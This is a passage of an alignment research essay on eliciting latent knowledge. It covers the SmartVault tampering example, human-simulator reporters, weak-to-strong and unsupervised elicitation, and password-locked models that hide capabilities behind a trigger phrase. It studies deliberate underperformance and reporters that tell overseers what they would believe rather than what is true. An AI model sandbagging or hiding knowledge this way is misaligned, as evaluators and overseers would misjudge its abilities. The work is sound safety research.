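so nobody can increase the information in a message by working on it. Usable information can increase. Decrypting a message does part of the work in advance, and a predictor that could do nothing with the encrypted text may do well with the result. This happens only if V lacks a predictor that first decrypts and then predicts. If every predictor in V could also run the decryption itself, doing it beforehand would add nothing.

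### A camera, a diamond and two neurons

A small version of the SmartVault shows the difference. Suppose its predictor contains two neurons. The first is 1 if the camera will show the diamond and 0 if it won't. The second is 1 if someone has tampered with the camera and 0 otherwise, and tampering always makes the camera show the opposite of the truth. The diamond is in the vault exactly when the two numbers differ, so the first neuron is in effect an encrypted answer and the second is its one-bit key.

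Let all four combinations be equally likely. Without the neurons, the best forecast is 50%, which costs one bit.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the two numbers and turns it into a probability. Putting weight on the first neuron improves the probe's forecast when nobody has tampered and worsens it when somebody has. These effects cancel, so the best linear probe gives both neurons zero weight and still has a loss of one bit.

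Now let the probe also use the product of the two numbers. With c for the first neuron and t for the second, it can compute

k × (−1 + 2c + 2t − 4ct),

which is k when the neurons differ and −k when they match. As k grows, the loss approaches zero.

| Predictors | Loss without the neurons | Loss with them | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Linear, plus the product | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
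| Linear, after someone supplies the product as a third input | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The Shannon information is one bit in every row. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which activations encode an answer in a highly nonlinear form. Their total information is high, but a linear predictor can use little of it.

If tampering is rare, the linear probe looks much better. Suppose tampering happens 10% of the time, and the diamond is there half the time either way. The best linear probe then assigns 90% probability to what the camera shows, and usable information averages 0.53 bits. This average combines a gain of 0.85 bits on days without tampering and a loss of 2.32 bits on days with it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses pointwise usable information to measure single cases. It is negative when a predictor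 would have done better to ignore its input, which happens here only on days with tampering, when the owner needs help.

Usable information and elicitation cost are related measures. For usable information, the tester fixes the tools and measures how well they predict, while for elicitation cost she fixes the accuracy and measures how much of a resource she needs to reach it. The researchers who disagreed about whether to restrict probes wanted a proper definition of ease of extraction, and usable information is one.

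Usable information doesn't account for the work of searching for a predictor, though. Its definition takes the minimum over every predictor in V, however hard that predictor would be to find. If V includes decryption with each possible 128-bit key, it includes decryption with the right key, so the thousand stored answers count as fully usable. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated reliably from samples if V isn't too complex, but their guarantee concerns the number of samples, not the work of finding the best predictor.

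### Structure and noise

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build limited computation into the measure of information itself. They consider programs P that assign probabilities to data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

length(P) + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, the structure that an observer with this much computing power can find in it. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer.

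Take a pseudorandom generator that stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits. The output has at most 128 bits of Shannon entropy, because the seed determines everything. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer without the seed, whose running time grows only polynomially, the time-bounded entropy of such output is nearly as large as its length. Its epiplexity is almost zero, since there is no structure to learn. (The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.)

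The result depends on a random seed that the observer doesn't have. If someone fixed the seed, the shortest description would include it, and describing the million bits would take little more than 128 bits. So epiplexity alone doesn't settle how much a search should cost either. In a footnote, Finzi and colleagues suggest a useful remedy, admitting only the models that a given training method can reach with a given network architecture. This would exclude a decryption program with the right key, because fine-tuning would never arrive at it.

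Their experiments show how much the tools matter. They used rows of 64 cells, each on or off, and rules that update each cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. They applied each rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15 (in the standard numbering), the models soon predicted the last row perfectly. With rule 54, they improved slowly but steadily, so this data had the most epiplexity. With rule 30, they made no progress.

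A few lines of ordinary code can calculate rule 30's output exactly with 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, far less computation than a language model uses for a single word. Finzi and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the output intractable to predict with limited computation. By the formal definition, the last row's time-bounded entropy given the first should be close to zero at any reasonable time limit. The experiment instead measured how random rule 30 looks to a language model in training.

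How hard a fact is to report also depends on the direction of the question. With only eight updates of rule 30, the models learned to predict the result from the starting row about as well as possible, but they had persistent trouble predicting the starting row from the result. They also had more trouble predicting a chess game's moves from its final position than the position from the moves. A tester who asks for a fact in the harder direction may conclude that the model doesn't have it.

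The time allowed for answering matters for the same reason. Nobody would say that a model knows the best chess moves just because it can recite the rules. Yet the rules determine the best move in every position, so the model has all the information about those moves in Shannon's sense. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, started from the rules and ended up with megabytes of information in its parameters. If an elicitation procedure lets a model calculate for a week, the tester should count that time when judging what the model knows.

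### Cheap for whom?

On this view, "the model knows p" means that a particular observer can elicit p at low cost with the tools they have. Whether the model counts as knowing p could already differ between users because the threshold depends on their purpose, but here the cost differs too.

The obvious objection is that what a model knows should depend only on the model. If someone posts the 128-bit key online, the model's parameters don't change, but by the cost criterion it now knows a thousand more facts. The criterion also seems unsuitable for predicting what a model will do, because the SmartVault's system chooses a plan based on what its predictor represents, regardless of the owner's skill with probes. Worse, a tester with poor tools will find that the model knows very little, so less competent testers will tend to give more reassuring reports.

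A defender of the criterion can point out that many ordinary properties are relative. Salt dissolves in water but not in oil, and some stars are visible only through a telescope. Once the tester states the observer and the tools, anyone can check her claim. The owner of the SmartVault can act only on answers she can get, and an attacker can misuse only what he can extract. When somebody publishes the key, the risk changes, so the safety verdict should change too.

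This defence works for questions about what people can get out of a model, but not for questions about what the model might do by itself. A linear probe gets nothing from the two neurons in the example, yet if a later layer of the predictor multiplies them, the predictor can act on whether the diamond is there. The relevant observer is then the rest of the network, so the question is what the model uses, and the tester no longer chooses the class of predictors.

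### Knowledge that goes into plans but not into answers

The Codex paper's second clause, which counts a model as capable of any task it must do to complete another task it can do, was meant to cover such cases. Barnes repeated the clause in *Call for research on evaluating alignment (funding + advice available)*, and a reader objected that it is useless without knowledge of the model's internals.

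The reader argued that we never learn from the outside that a model performs task X on the way to Y. We learn at most that it does something whose result logically implies the result of X. For example, a model might add three-digit numbers by looking up the answers in a memorised table of 810,000 sums. The table implies that 3 + 4 = 7, because it contains 103 + 104 = 207, but the model never adds single digits. Its success shows only that it contains enough information to add them. If it could separate out the single digits, prompting or fine-tuning ought to reveal this, so the first clause would already cover the case.

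Barnes agreed that the clause needs assumptions about what happens inside the model. She was willing to overlook the difference between having X and having X bundled with something else, since a little thought or learning might be enough to separate X from the rest. She cared about whether the model could use X in a plan to successfully outsmart people who don't know X.

She then described a case in which the first clause fails. The part of a model that works out X might be connected to the part that makes plans but not to the part that produces output, and fine-tuning might not be able to connect them. She compared this to subconscious knowledge, which helps people achieve things although they can't report it or train themselves to. (A native speaker can often tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say which rule it breaks.)

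The reader found this plausible but thought such cases are good evidence of an ability but don't demonstrate it, and that failed fine-tuning is some evidence against the ability. The reader also distinguished doing arithmetic from outputting it. A model usually performs the steps it needs for Y internally, so showing that it performs them doesn't show that it could state the results. The second clause therefore can't prove that a model is withholding an answer it could give.

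Barnes's case is probably rarer in neural networks than in people. A tester can attach a probe to any layer, so a fact with no connection to the output stays hidden only if it is also in a form that no probe can easily read.

Christiano and colleagues give an example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three short rules. Their imagined predictor models the individual cells. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they talk about objects, such as one that moves diagonally. To report where an object is, a reporter has to contain the exact pattern of cells that makes it up. A pattern that fills a 100-by-100 square could take 10,000 bits to write down, far more than the rules. The reporter therefore has to be long, even though the predictor uses those cells in every forecast.

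### Could use replace cost?

In an appendix on what "knowledge" means, Christiano and colleagues list signs that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave. Several concern the question, which must clearly be about something real, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. The better answer must differ greatly from the one given, and people must roughly understand the observable effects of whatever the question is about. The model must understand how people talk about that subject, and it would answer correctly where people could check, if doing so lowered its loss.

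The other signs concern whether the model uses the diamond's location. The best possible predictions must depend on where the diamond is. Some feature of the model's computation must reliably track the diamond, and this must lower the model's loss. That feature must also help on the particular input being considered, so that the model's output there does much better than it would have if the diamond had been somewhere else.

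Christiano and colleagues don't offer this as a definition. A model might know something without meeting every condition, and they can imagine one that meets them all but intuitively doesn't know it. They leave hard cases to human judgement and think the failures they discuss are clear enough without a definition. In an online discussion of the paper, Christiano said more briefly that a model knows the value of X only if it behaves differently depending on X in order to get a lower loss, whether or not it has any insight into doing so. He also said the lack of a precise definition was the main way the problem itself remained ill-defined.

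A tester can check whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature and measuring how the model's loss changes. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor has an average loss of 0.2 bits on a hundred plans that tamper with the camera. The tester sets the tampering neuron to 0 and runs the same plans again. If the loss rises to 3 bits, the predictor was using that neuron. If the loss stays at 0.2, the neuron may still track tampering perfectly, but the predictor doesn't depend on it, or at least not on it alone.

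This has a real advantage over measuring cost. Better tools make it easier to discover what a model uses, but they don't change what it uses. The criterion also agrees with intuition about the courier, because a model that never decrypts its stored answers doesn't use them. But the two criteria often disagree:

| Fact | Does the model use it? | Can a tester elicit it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Burkina Faso, before the quiz | Yes, to predict text about the country | Yes |
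| Birthdays that a model has learned to suppress | No, or hardly | Yes, by retraining on other birthdays |
| The position of a large object in the Game of Life | Yes, through its cells | No |
| The thousand encrypted answers | No | Only with the key |

The suppressed birthdays are the best reason not to judge what a model knows only by the facts it uses. Deeb and Roger recovered most of them, although the model had stopped giving them. An evaluator who looked only at the facts this model currently uses would badly underestimate what an attacker could extract.

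Defining knowledge by use also requires a threshold, because forcing a neuron to 0 might raise the loss by 3 bits or by 0.003. The reader's objection to the second clause applies here too. A neuron that responds to tampering might also respond to a power cut, and forcing it to 0 would remove both responses. In the Game of Life, no single feature corresponds to the object, so it is debatable whether the predictor uses the object's position or only the positions of its cells.

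Christiano suggested that the cost of eliciting a fact might be limited if the predictor uses that fact. If knowledge is whatever a predictor uses to get a low loss, there is some hope that a reporter needn't be more complex than the relevant part of the predictor, plus an amount that depends only on how people model the world. The Game of Life example counts against this, unless we say that the predictor knows only about cells. Even if this hope is justified, the cost could keep growing with the size of the predictor. A reporter with 0.1% as many parameters as its predictor would have seven million for a model with seven billion, and a billion for a model with a trillion. A fixed threshold might then exclude facts that very large models use all the time, so it may be better to let the threshold grow with the model.

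Christiano and colleagues need both criteria. They judge which answers a reporter should have given partly by what information the model uses, and their formal statement of the problem limits the computation. Training the model together with its reporter may take about as much computation as training the original model, and the result must run in similar time. This limit allows far more than the "much smaller" quantity of data in the Codex paper, but it would still rule out trying 2^128 keys.

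Evidence that a model uses a fact is most valuable to a tester when elicitation fails. Suppose changing a feature shows that the SmartVault's predictor relies on whether someone has tampered with the camera, but no reporter the owner has the resources to build reveals the tampering. The owner then knows that the weakness is in her elicitation procedure, and she shouldn't accept the plan just because the reporter didn't flag a problem.

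## Why a cheap answer need not be a truthful one

Suppose the owner of the SmartVault trains a reporter on videos in which anyone can tell what happened to the diamond. She then tests it on a thousand similar videos, and it gets every answer right. Eliciting these answers took far fewer resources than her threshold allows. She still can't conclude that the reporter will reveal a theft she can't see, because two very different reporters would have passed the same test.

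Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters in a simplified world where the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose probabilities depend on one another. The people's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The predictor's network might instead record what is at each point in space. A truthful reporter, which they call the direct translator, finds the diamond in the predictor's network and converts its position into the people's terms. A human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

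### Two reporters with the same training loss

People can label only the cases they understand. In those cases their beliefs are true, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Testing on held-out videos doesn't separate them either, because those videos come from the same easy cases. The reporters disagree only when a plan fools people, and people can't label those cases.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows this limit in a causal diagram, using the example of an AI system that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. The developers also want it to report whether the sun was shining, but they don't observe this themselves. Their feedback therefore can't depend directly on the sunshine, and the diagram has no arrow from the sunshine to the feedback.

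Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If people mislabel a video because it misled them, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and the truthful reporter doesn't, so the simulator fits the data better.

To get better labels, the owner could have a trusted colleague operate the vault, stage thefts by tampering with the camera in ways that other people would miss, and label the videos herself. This rules out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would label all the staged thefts correctly and fail when the SmartVault's own system found a trick that no person could. Christiano and colleagues also consider giving the person who stages the thefts AI assistants that teach her new science, but the same problem arises with a reporter that simulates a better-informed viewer.

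### When the cheaper reporter is the wrong one

Suppose the truthful reporter takes 5,000 bits to specify, given the model, and the human simulator takes 2,000. Both fall below a threshold of 10,000 bits, and a tester who looks for the procedure that takes the fewest bits will find the simulator. Lowering the threshold to 3,000 bits would exclude the truthful reporter and keep the simulator.

(As a description of how people think, 2,000 bits would be absurdly short. But a model that has learned from human writing already predicts what people would say, so the reporter may only have to make use of that ability.)

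A tester might add a penalty on cost, so that training minimises the loss plus some multiple of the reporter's length. If the losses are equal, the penalty selects the shorter reporter, however small the multiple:

| Truthful reporter | Human simulator | Within 10,000 bits | The penalty selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 bits | 2,000 bits | Both | The simulator |
| 2,000 bits | 5,000 bits | Both | The truthful reporter |
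| 5,000 bits | 20,000 bits | The truthful reporter | The truthful reporter |
| 20,000 bits | 2,000 bits | The simulator | The simulator |

So the penalty works only if it happens to be lower for the truthful reporter. The tester usually can't check this, because she doesn't have both reporters to compare.

Even then, errors in the labels can reverse the result. Take the table's second row, which favours the truthful reporter by 3,000 bits, and suppose people mislabel 2% of the videos in ways that the simulator predicts perfectly. The tester chooses the reporter with the shortest total description, which includes the reporter itself and the bits needed to correct its answers to match the labels. Correcting the truthful reporter takes H(0.02), or about 0.14 bits per label. After about 21,000 labels, these corrections outweigh its advantage, and the tester chooses the simulator.

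Collecting more labels of the same quality would only help the simulator. If more careful labelling reduced the error rate to 0.1%, the truthful reporter would keep its lead up to about 263,000 labels. The dangerous errors are those that people make consistently. Random slips matter much less, because the simulator can't predict them either.

### Penalties on complexity and computation time

Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would always select the truthful reporter. They treated the search as a game in which one player proposes a training method and another describes a possible world where it fails. They rejected a method if it failed in even one plausible world, however unlikely, because they wanted methods that would keep working as systems became far more capable.

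Penalising complexity favours a truthful reporter over a human simulator only when the truthful reporter is simpler. It may well be, since the simulator needs a complete model of how people reason, while the truthful reporter needs only to locate human concepts in the predictor, and just a few of them if it answers a single question. But the simulator's length depends only on the people, whereas the truthful reporter's can grow with the predictor. Suppose the simulator takes 2,000 bits. Suppose also that the predictor describes the world in terms of molecules, atoms or something finer, and that each layer between its description and ours adds 500 bits to the translation. The truthful reporter is then shorter than the simulator if there are three layers, at 1,500 bits, but longer if there are ten, at 5,000.

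A reader objected in an online discussion that the simulator should grow too, because it has to imitate people who have learned as much as they can from AI assistants, and more computation also makes those assistants better. Christiano agreed that this applies to some extent, but thought it less clear for complexity than for computation time, since there may be a fixed limit to the complexity of the best theory people could reach by doing science.

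A penalty on computation time relies on a different advantage of the truthful reporter, which is that it can reuse what the predictor has already computed. The simulator has to compute what a person would infer from the video, even to answer one question. The time saved by the truthful reporter may increase as the predictor grows. But the penalty can fail in a world where human inferences are easy to compute. The simulator's running time then does not grow with the predictor, and a truthful reporter that has to read enough of a huge predictor's variables will be slower.

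The tester could try to prevent this by adding questions that are hard for the simulator to answer from the video but easy for the truthful reporter. A question about an encrypted message on the screen, for example, might be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about overcoming this counterexample than the one for complexity, and they left open whether a clever choice of questions could make the penalty work.

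"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for using the predictor's later results, since a simulator needs the finished video and a truthful reporter needs only the results up to the theft. But a robber might first rig the camera to always show the diamond, and decide later whether to steal it. People are then certain to believe that the diamond is safe, even if he steals it, so a simulator can answer "safe" without using the later results.

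None of these failures shows that every possible penalty must fail. When the report came out, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

### How expensive the truthful reporter could become

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, ranked versions of the problem by how much computation the truthful reporter might need. He concluded that the hardest version, which sets no limit, is intractable. This is probably because any training process searches only up to some level of complexity and would miss a reporter above it.

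Demski also proposed a measure that could make such a limit precise. An agent has L-knowledge of an answer if it can run a program that finds the answer in every situation, and

program length + log₂(running time) < L.

A program of six bits that takes eight steps scores 6 + log₂ 8 = 9. Unlike program length alone, this measure penalizes trying every encryption key. A search through 2¹²⁸ keys adds 128 to the score, about as much as writing the right key into the program.

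Christiano replied that he hoped the truthful reporter would stay small relative to the predictor, in which case training the two together might be only slightly harder than training the predictor alone. But a penalty on length might still not select the truthful reporter. If it is always 0.1% as long as the predictor, and the simulator stays at 2,000 bits, the simulator is shorter once the predictor exceeds two million bits, which is tiny for a modern model.

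Another researcher doubted the limit itself. The predictor might represent the diamond's position and the vault's boundaries without calculating whether the diamond is inside the vault. The reporter would then have to do that calculation. For other questions the extra calculations could be much longer, and the predictor's size does not limit their length.

### A reporter that uses the model's state as a random seed

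Soon after the report appeared, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for new proposals. *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas among the 197 entries and the counterexamples to them.

Some contestants started from pairs of situations that produce the same video, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen and the camera hacked. A human simulator gives the same answer in both situations, while a truthful reporter gives different answers. These contestants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state.

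A bad reporter can satisfy this requirement by using the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose that people who saw a certain video would think a theft 10% likely, and that a theft occurred in 100 of 1,000 cases that look like it. The bad reporter answers "stolen" for one internal state in ten, chosen without regard to the diamond. Its answers depend on the predictor's internals and vary as much as a truthful reporter's, but on average it catches only 10 of the 100 thefts and raises 90 false alarms. Adding the random choice to a simulator that uses little computation takes very little more, so a penalty on computation wouldn't rule out this reporter.

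Other contestants wanted to reward answers that help a second AI system, for example by letting it guess the predictor's activations. Random answers would be hard to use for this. But a reporter could pass information to the second system through its choice of words, or through answers that people can't check, such as what it says is happening on the far side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that needed a more elaborate counterexample than this one.

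### Strong models trained on a weak model's labels

All these counterexamples are imaginary. Experiments can show which kind of reporter tends to result from training in practice, provided that the experimenters have the true answers and the source of the labels doesn't.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the fallible human. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels and measured

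performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the student is the large model trained on the small one's labels, and the ceiling is its score with correct labels. A student that perfectly imitated its supervisor would score zero.

When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the student typically recovered about half of the gap. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. They interpret the results as elicitation, in which the weak labels bring out what the strong model already knows.

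Because the experimenters had the correct labels, this design can detect a student that merely simulates its supervisor, but it can't easily detect partial simulation. Suppose the supervisor gets 60 of 100 questions right, makes 20 scattered mistakes, and gets the other 20 wrong by following a false rule. A student that corrects all the scattered mistakes but copies the rule scores 80. If the ceiling is 100, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling, although it still gets all 20 of the false-rule questions wrong.

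A small model's mistakes may also be harder to imitate than a person's. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) analyses students that inherit only the parts of a supervisor's error they can represent. Models trained on human writing can probably represent human misconceptions very well, so they might inherit more of a human supervisor's errors than GPT-4 inherited from a GPT-2-level supervisor. The confidence reward could then do harm, because a student may be as confident about what people believe as about what is true.

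One explanation listed in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) is that training stops before the student has fully absorbed the supervisor's errors. Stopping early would favour the truth only if the student learns the truth faster than the errors. If the human simulator is easier to learn, stopping early favours the simulator.

Newer work tries to deal with bad labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors and data with systematic biases, and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the weak model's activations to predict which of its labels are correct, and trains the student on those. On world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, the resulting student did as well as one trained on correct labels, and sometimes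 better. Both papers use problems with known answers, so they can detect a student that copies its supervisor. But a filter for correct labels presumably has to learn from labels that somebody has checked, and the SmartVault's owner can check only the easy ones.

### Models trained to give wrong answers to Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name is "Bob". On addition problems, for instance, a model given "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it marks 27 + 41 = 78 as true and 27 + 41 = 68 as false. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 altered models.

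They trained linear probes on prompts containing "Alice" and tested them on prompts containing "Bob". They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between the untruthful and truthful contexts. It still recovered 75% when trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The probes did best in the middle layers and became less predictable in later ones.

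This setup is close in structure to the original problem. On Alice's prompts, the truth and the answer the model is about to give agree on every training example, so a probe could have learned to track either one. The two differ only on Bob's prompts, so testing on them distinguishes a probe that reports the truth from one that repeats the model's output. On those prompts, the probes mostly followed the truth.

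But it doesn't test for a human simulator. To do that, Mallen and colleagues would need a judge who is right about all the easy questions and wrong about some of the hard ones, and a model that can predict the judge's answers. They could then train the probe on the judge's labels for the easy questions and check whether it gives the judge's answers or the correct ones on the hard questions. Bob can't be that judge, because he is wrong about easy questions too, so Alice's labels for those questions already rule out his answers.

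### Elicitation without trusted labels

If human labels teach a model what people believe, it makes sense to try doing without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a set of statements as true or false, and search for the labels with the highest score:

score = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labels) − number of contradictions.

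Here xᵢ is a statement, yᵢ its label, P the model's probability, and α a weight. The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all reflect one concept. The count of contradictions penalises labellings that, for example, mark two different answers to the same maths problem as correct. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the labels.

The method did as well as training on correct labels on maths problems and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In another task, the model was given pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. Human annotators got 60% right and the method got 80%. A reporter that simulated those annotators would have scored about 60%, so this task can distinguish it from a truthful reporter, and the result favours the truthful one. TruthfulQA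 can distinguish a truthful reporter from one that simulates a misinformed person, but not from one that simulates an expert, because an expert would also give the right answers.

The score does not measure truth, however. "The diamond is safe whenever the video shows it" is also a single concept, and it need not produce contradictions. The method finds whichever concept stands out most to the model. When Wen and colleagues used the method to pick the better of two poems, and secretly defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, it did no better than guessing.

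In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested elicitation methods on data where another feature stands out more than the truth. They gave a model one correct and one incorrect solution to each maths problem, and stated in the prompt that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

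They also used statements by public figures, each with one label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. This included probes trained with correct labels on the easier task of picking the larger of two numbers.

The experimenters knew the true answers and had made the competing feature independent of them, so they could detect a reporter that follows someone's opinion. They found several that did so, at least in part. A reporter that always followed the character would have scored 50% on the maths problems, so a fall of about 10 points suggests a mixture of truth and agreement. Canavan and colleagues didn't test any methods that fine-tune the model, so their results don't directly apply to the full method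 of Wen and colleagues. They warn that without correct labels, failures of this kind may go unnoticed.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* instead tells the model during training how good its evaluator is. In its arithmetic experiment, a user proposes an answer to a one-digit sum and the model judges it. Correcting a wrong answer earns a reward of 1, and agreeing with it earns s, which ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. The prompt describes how easily the evaluator is swayed, which corresponds to s. After training, the researchers described an evaluator who gives no credit for false agreement, a level the model had never seen. The model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, three of which failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree.

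The rewards were less misleading than they sound. Whenever s was below 1, correcting the user earned more reward than agreeing, so the model had seen evaluators who rewarded the truth and had to extend the pattern to a stricter one. The design can distinguish a truthful model from one that flatters the user, but not from one that simulates a strict human judge, because a strict judge makes no mistakes in one-digit addition. Separating those two would require problems that the strict judge gets wrong and the model can solve.

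### What a low cost is still evidence of

The cost of elicitation still bears on whether a model has the information. The probes in the quirky models were linear and were trained without labels for any of Bob's prompts, yet they recovered most of the truth that the models had learned to contradict. Such a simple procedure could hardly have solved the hard questions by itself.

The owner of the SmartVault can run a similar test on staged thefts that fool every viewer. She trains one reporter on the predictor's internals and another, in the same way, on only the plan and the predicted video. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* uses this kind of control on verbalisers and finds that for some tasks the original input is enough. Suppose that on thefts held out of training, the reporter with access to the internals is right 95% of the time and the other does no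 better than chance. If training the first reporter also took few resources, the predictor very probably contains information about the thefts in an easily extracted form. She has to compare accuracy because the answers of a reporter that used the internals only as a random seed would also depend on them.

She would then have good evidence that the predictor represents the kinds of tampering her colleague staged. But if the tampering were of a kind no person could have staged, she still would not know whether the reporter's "yes" described the diamond itself or only what she would believe about it.

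## Fine-tuning budgets in capability evaluations

Someone who tests a model for dangerous abilities before its release usually has the answer key, unlike the owner of the SmartVault, who can't check the answers she most wants. The tester worries that the model will score much worse than it could, so she often fine-tunes it first. If it still scores badly, she reports that it lacks the ability.

An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to test for an ability could nearly always train it for longer. A model that fails a chemistry test today would probably pass after training on another billion words of chemistry, and if that counted, almost every large model would have almost every ability. The evaluator therefore has to stop somewhere. If she stops after 500 examples and reports that the model lacks the ability, she means that 500 examples didn't raise it to the pass mark. She is defining ability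 by the cost of eliciting it, with her budget as the threshold, even if she doesn't say so.

Whether 500 examples are enough depends on how much training it takes to bring out an ability that a model already has. To measure that, researchers need models with hidden abilities of a known size.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models of this kind. By their definitions, a model "exhibits" a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and "possesses" it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the capability. For translation from French, it might tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from an evaluator if she doesn't know a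 prompt that brings it out.

Greenblatt and colleagues hid capabilities by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which doesn't help solve the problem. A model's score with the password shows what it can do, and its score without the password is what an evaluator unaware of the password would see. The researchers then fine-tuned these models without using the password and measured how much of the difference between the two scores they recovered.

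The main tasks were writing programs, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers many academic subjects. On every task except MMLU, training on four correct demonstrations worked almost as well as training on 512, and a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because an MMLU answer is only a letter, while a program or worked solution gives the model more information and is harder to memorise. An evaluator with ten examples would probably find a hidden ability to program but might miss hidden knowledge of biology.

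Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked other subjects too. In maths, 512 demonstrations from a single category worked as well as 512 drawn from all categories, while on MMLU the result varied with the subject. The transfer generally held even when each subject had its own password. This helps an evaluator who can't write demonstrations of the most dangerous tasks, as long as the model is also underperforming on the tasks she can demonstrate.

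The number of examples needed to unlock a model also depends on how it was locked. Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models to apply sequences of simple functions. They locked some from the start of training and locked others by fine-tuning them after they had learned the whole skill. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. Among the others, those locked with more fine-tuning data were harder to unlock.

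### When good demonstrations are missing

A budget of 500 examples doesn't specify how good the examples are. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned password-locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but worse than they did with the password. More demonstrations of the same quality didn't raise them to that level. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens conclusions from tests such as Anthropic's tests of its model Claude 3, which it fine-tuned on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

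Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations can also fail to elicit a capability. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, fine-tuning on reference explanations never brought the locked model close to its score with the password, probably because it couldn't imitate them well. Fine-tuning on explanations written by the strong model that the locked one had learned to imitate did bring it close, but an evaluator wouldn't normally have those explanations.

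Reinforcement learning may still work when nobody can write good demonstrations but somebody can recognise a correct answer. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model make 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds and trained it on the best 64 from each round. This required 32,000 graded attempts for abilities that a few demonstrations could unlock. The training recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes, provided the weak model that the locked one imitated was good enough.

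In maths, the weak model had only one billion parameters and performed so badly that imitating it rarely produced a correct solution. Suppose a locked model solves 5% of problems. A round of 640 attempts contains about 32 correct ones, so half of the 64 used for training are correct. If another locked model solves only one problem in 10,000, most rounds contain no correct attempts, and all 50 rounds produce about three. The ability may be just as strong in both models, but an evaluator with this budget would find it only in the first.

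The small number of demonstrations needed probably makes fine-tuning look more reliable than it would be in practice. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the models to do these tasks well when they saw the password, so the good answers may have been unusually easy to recover. They expect that an ability nobody deliberately hid could take many more demonstrations to elicit.

### "The Elicitation Game" and its successors

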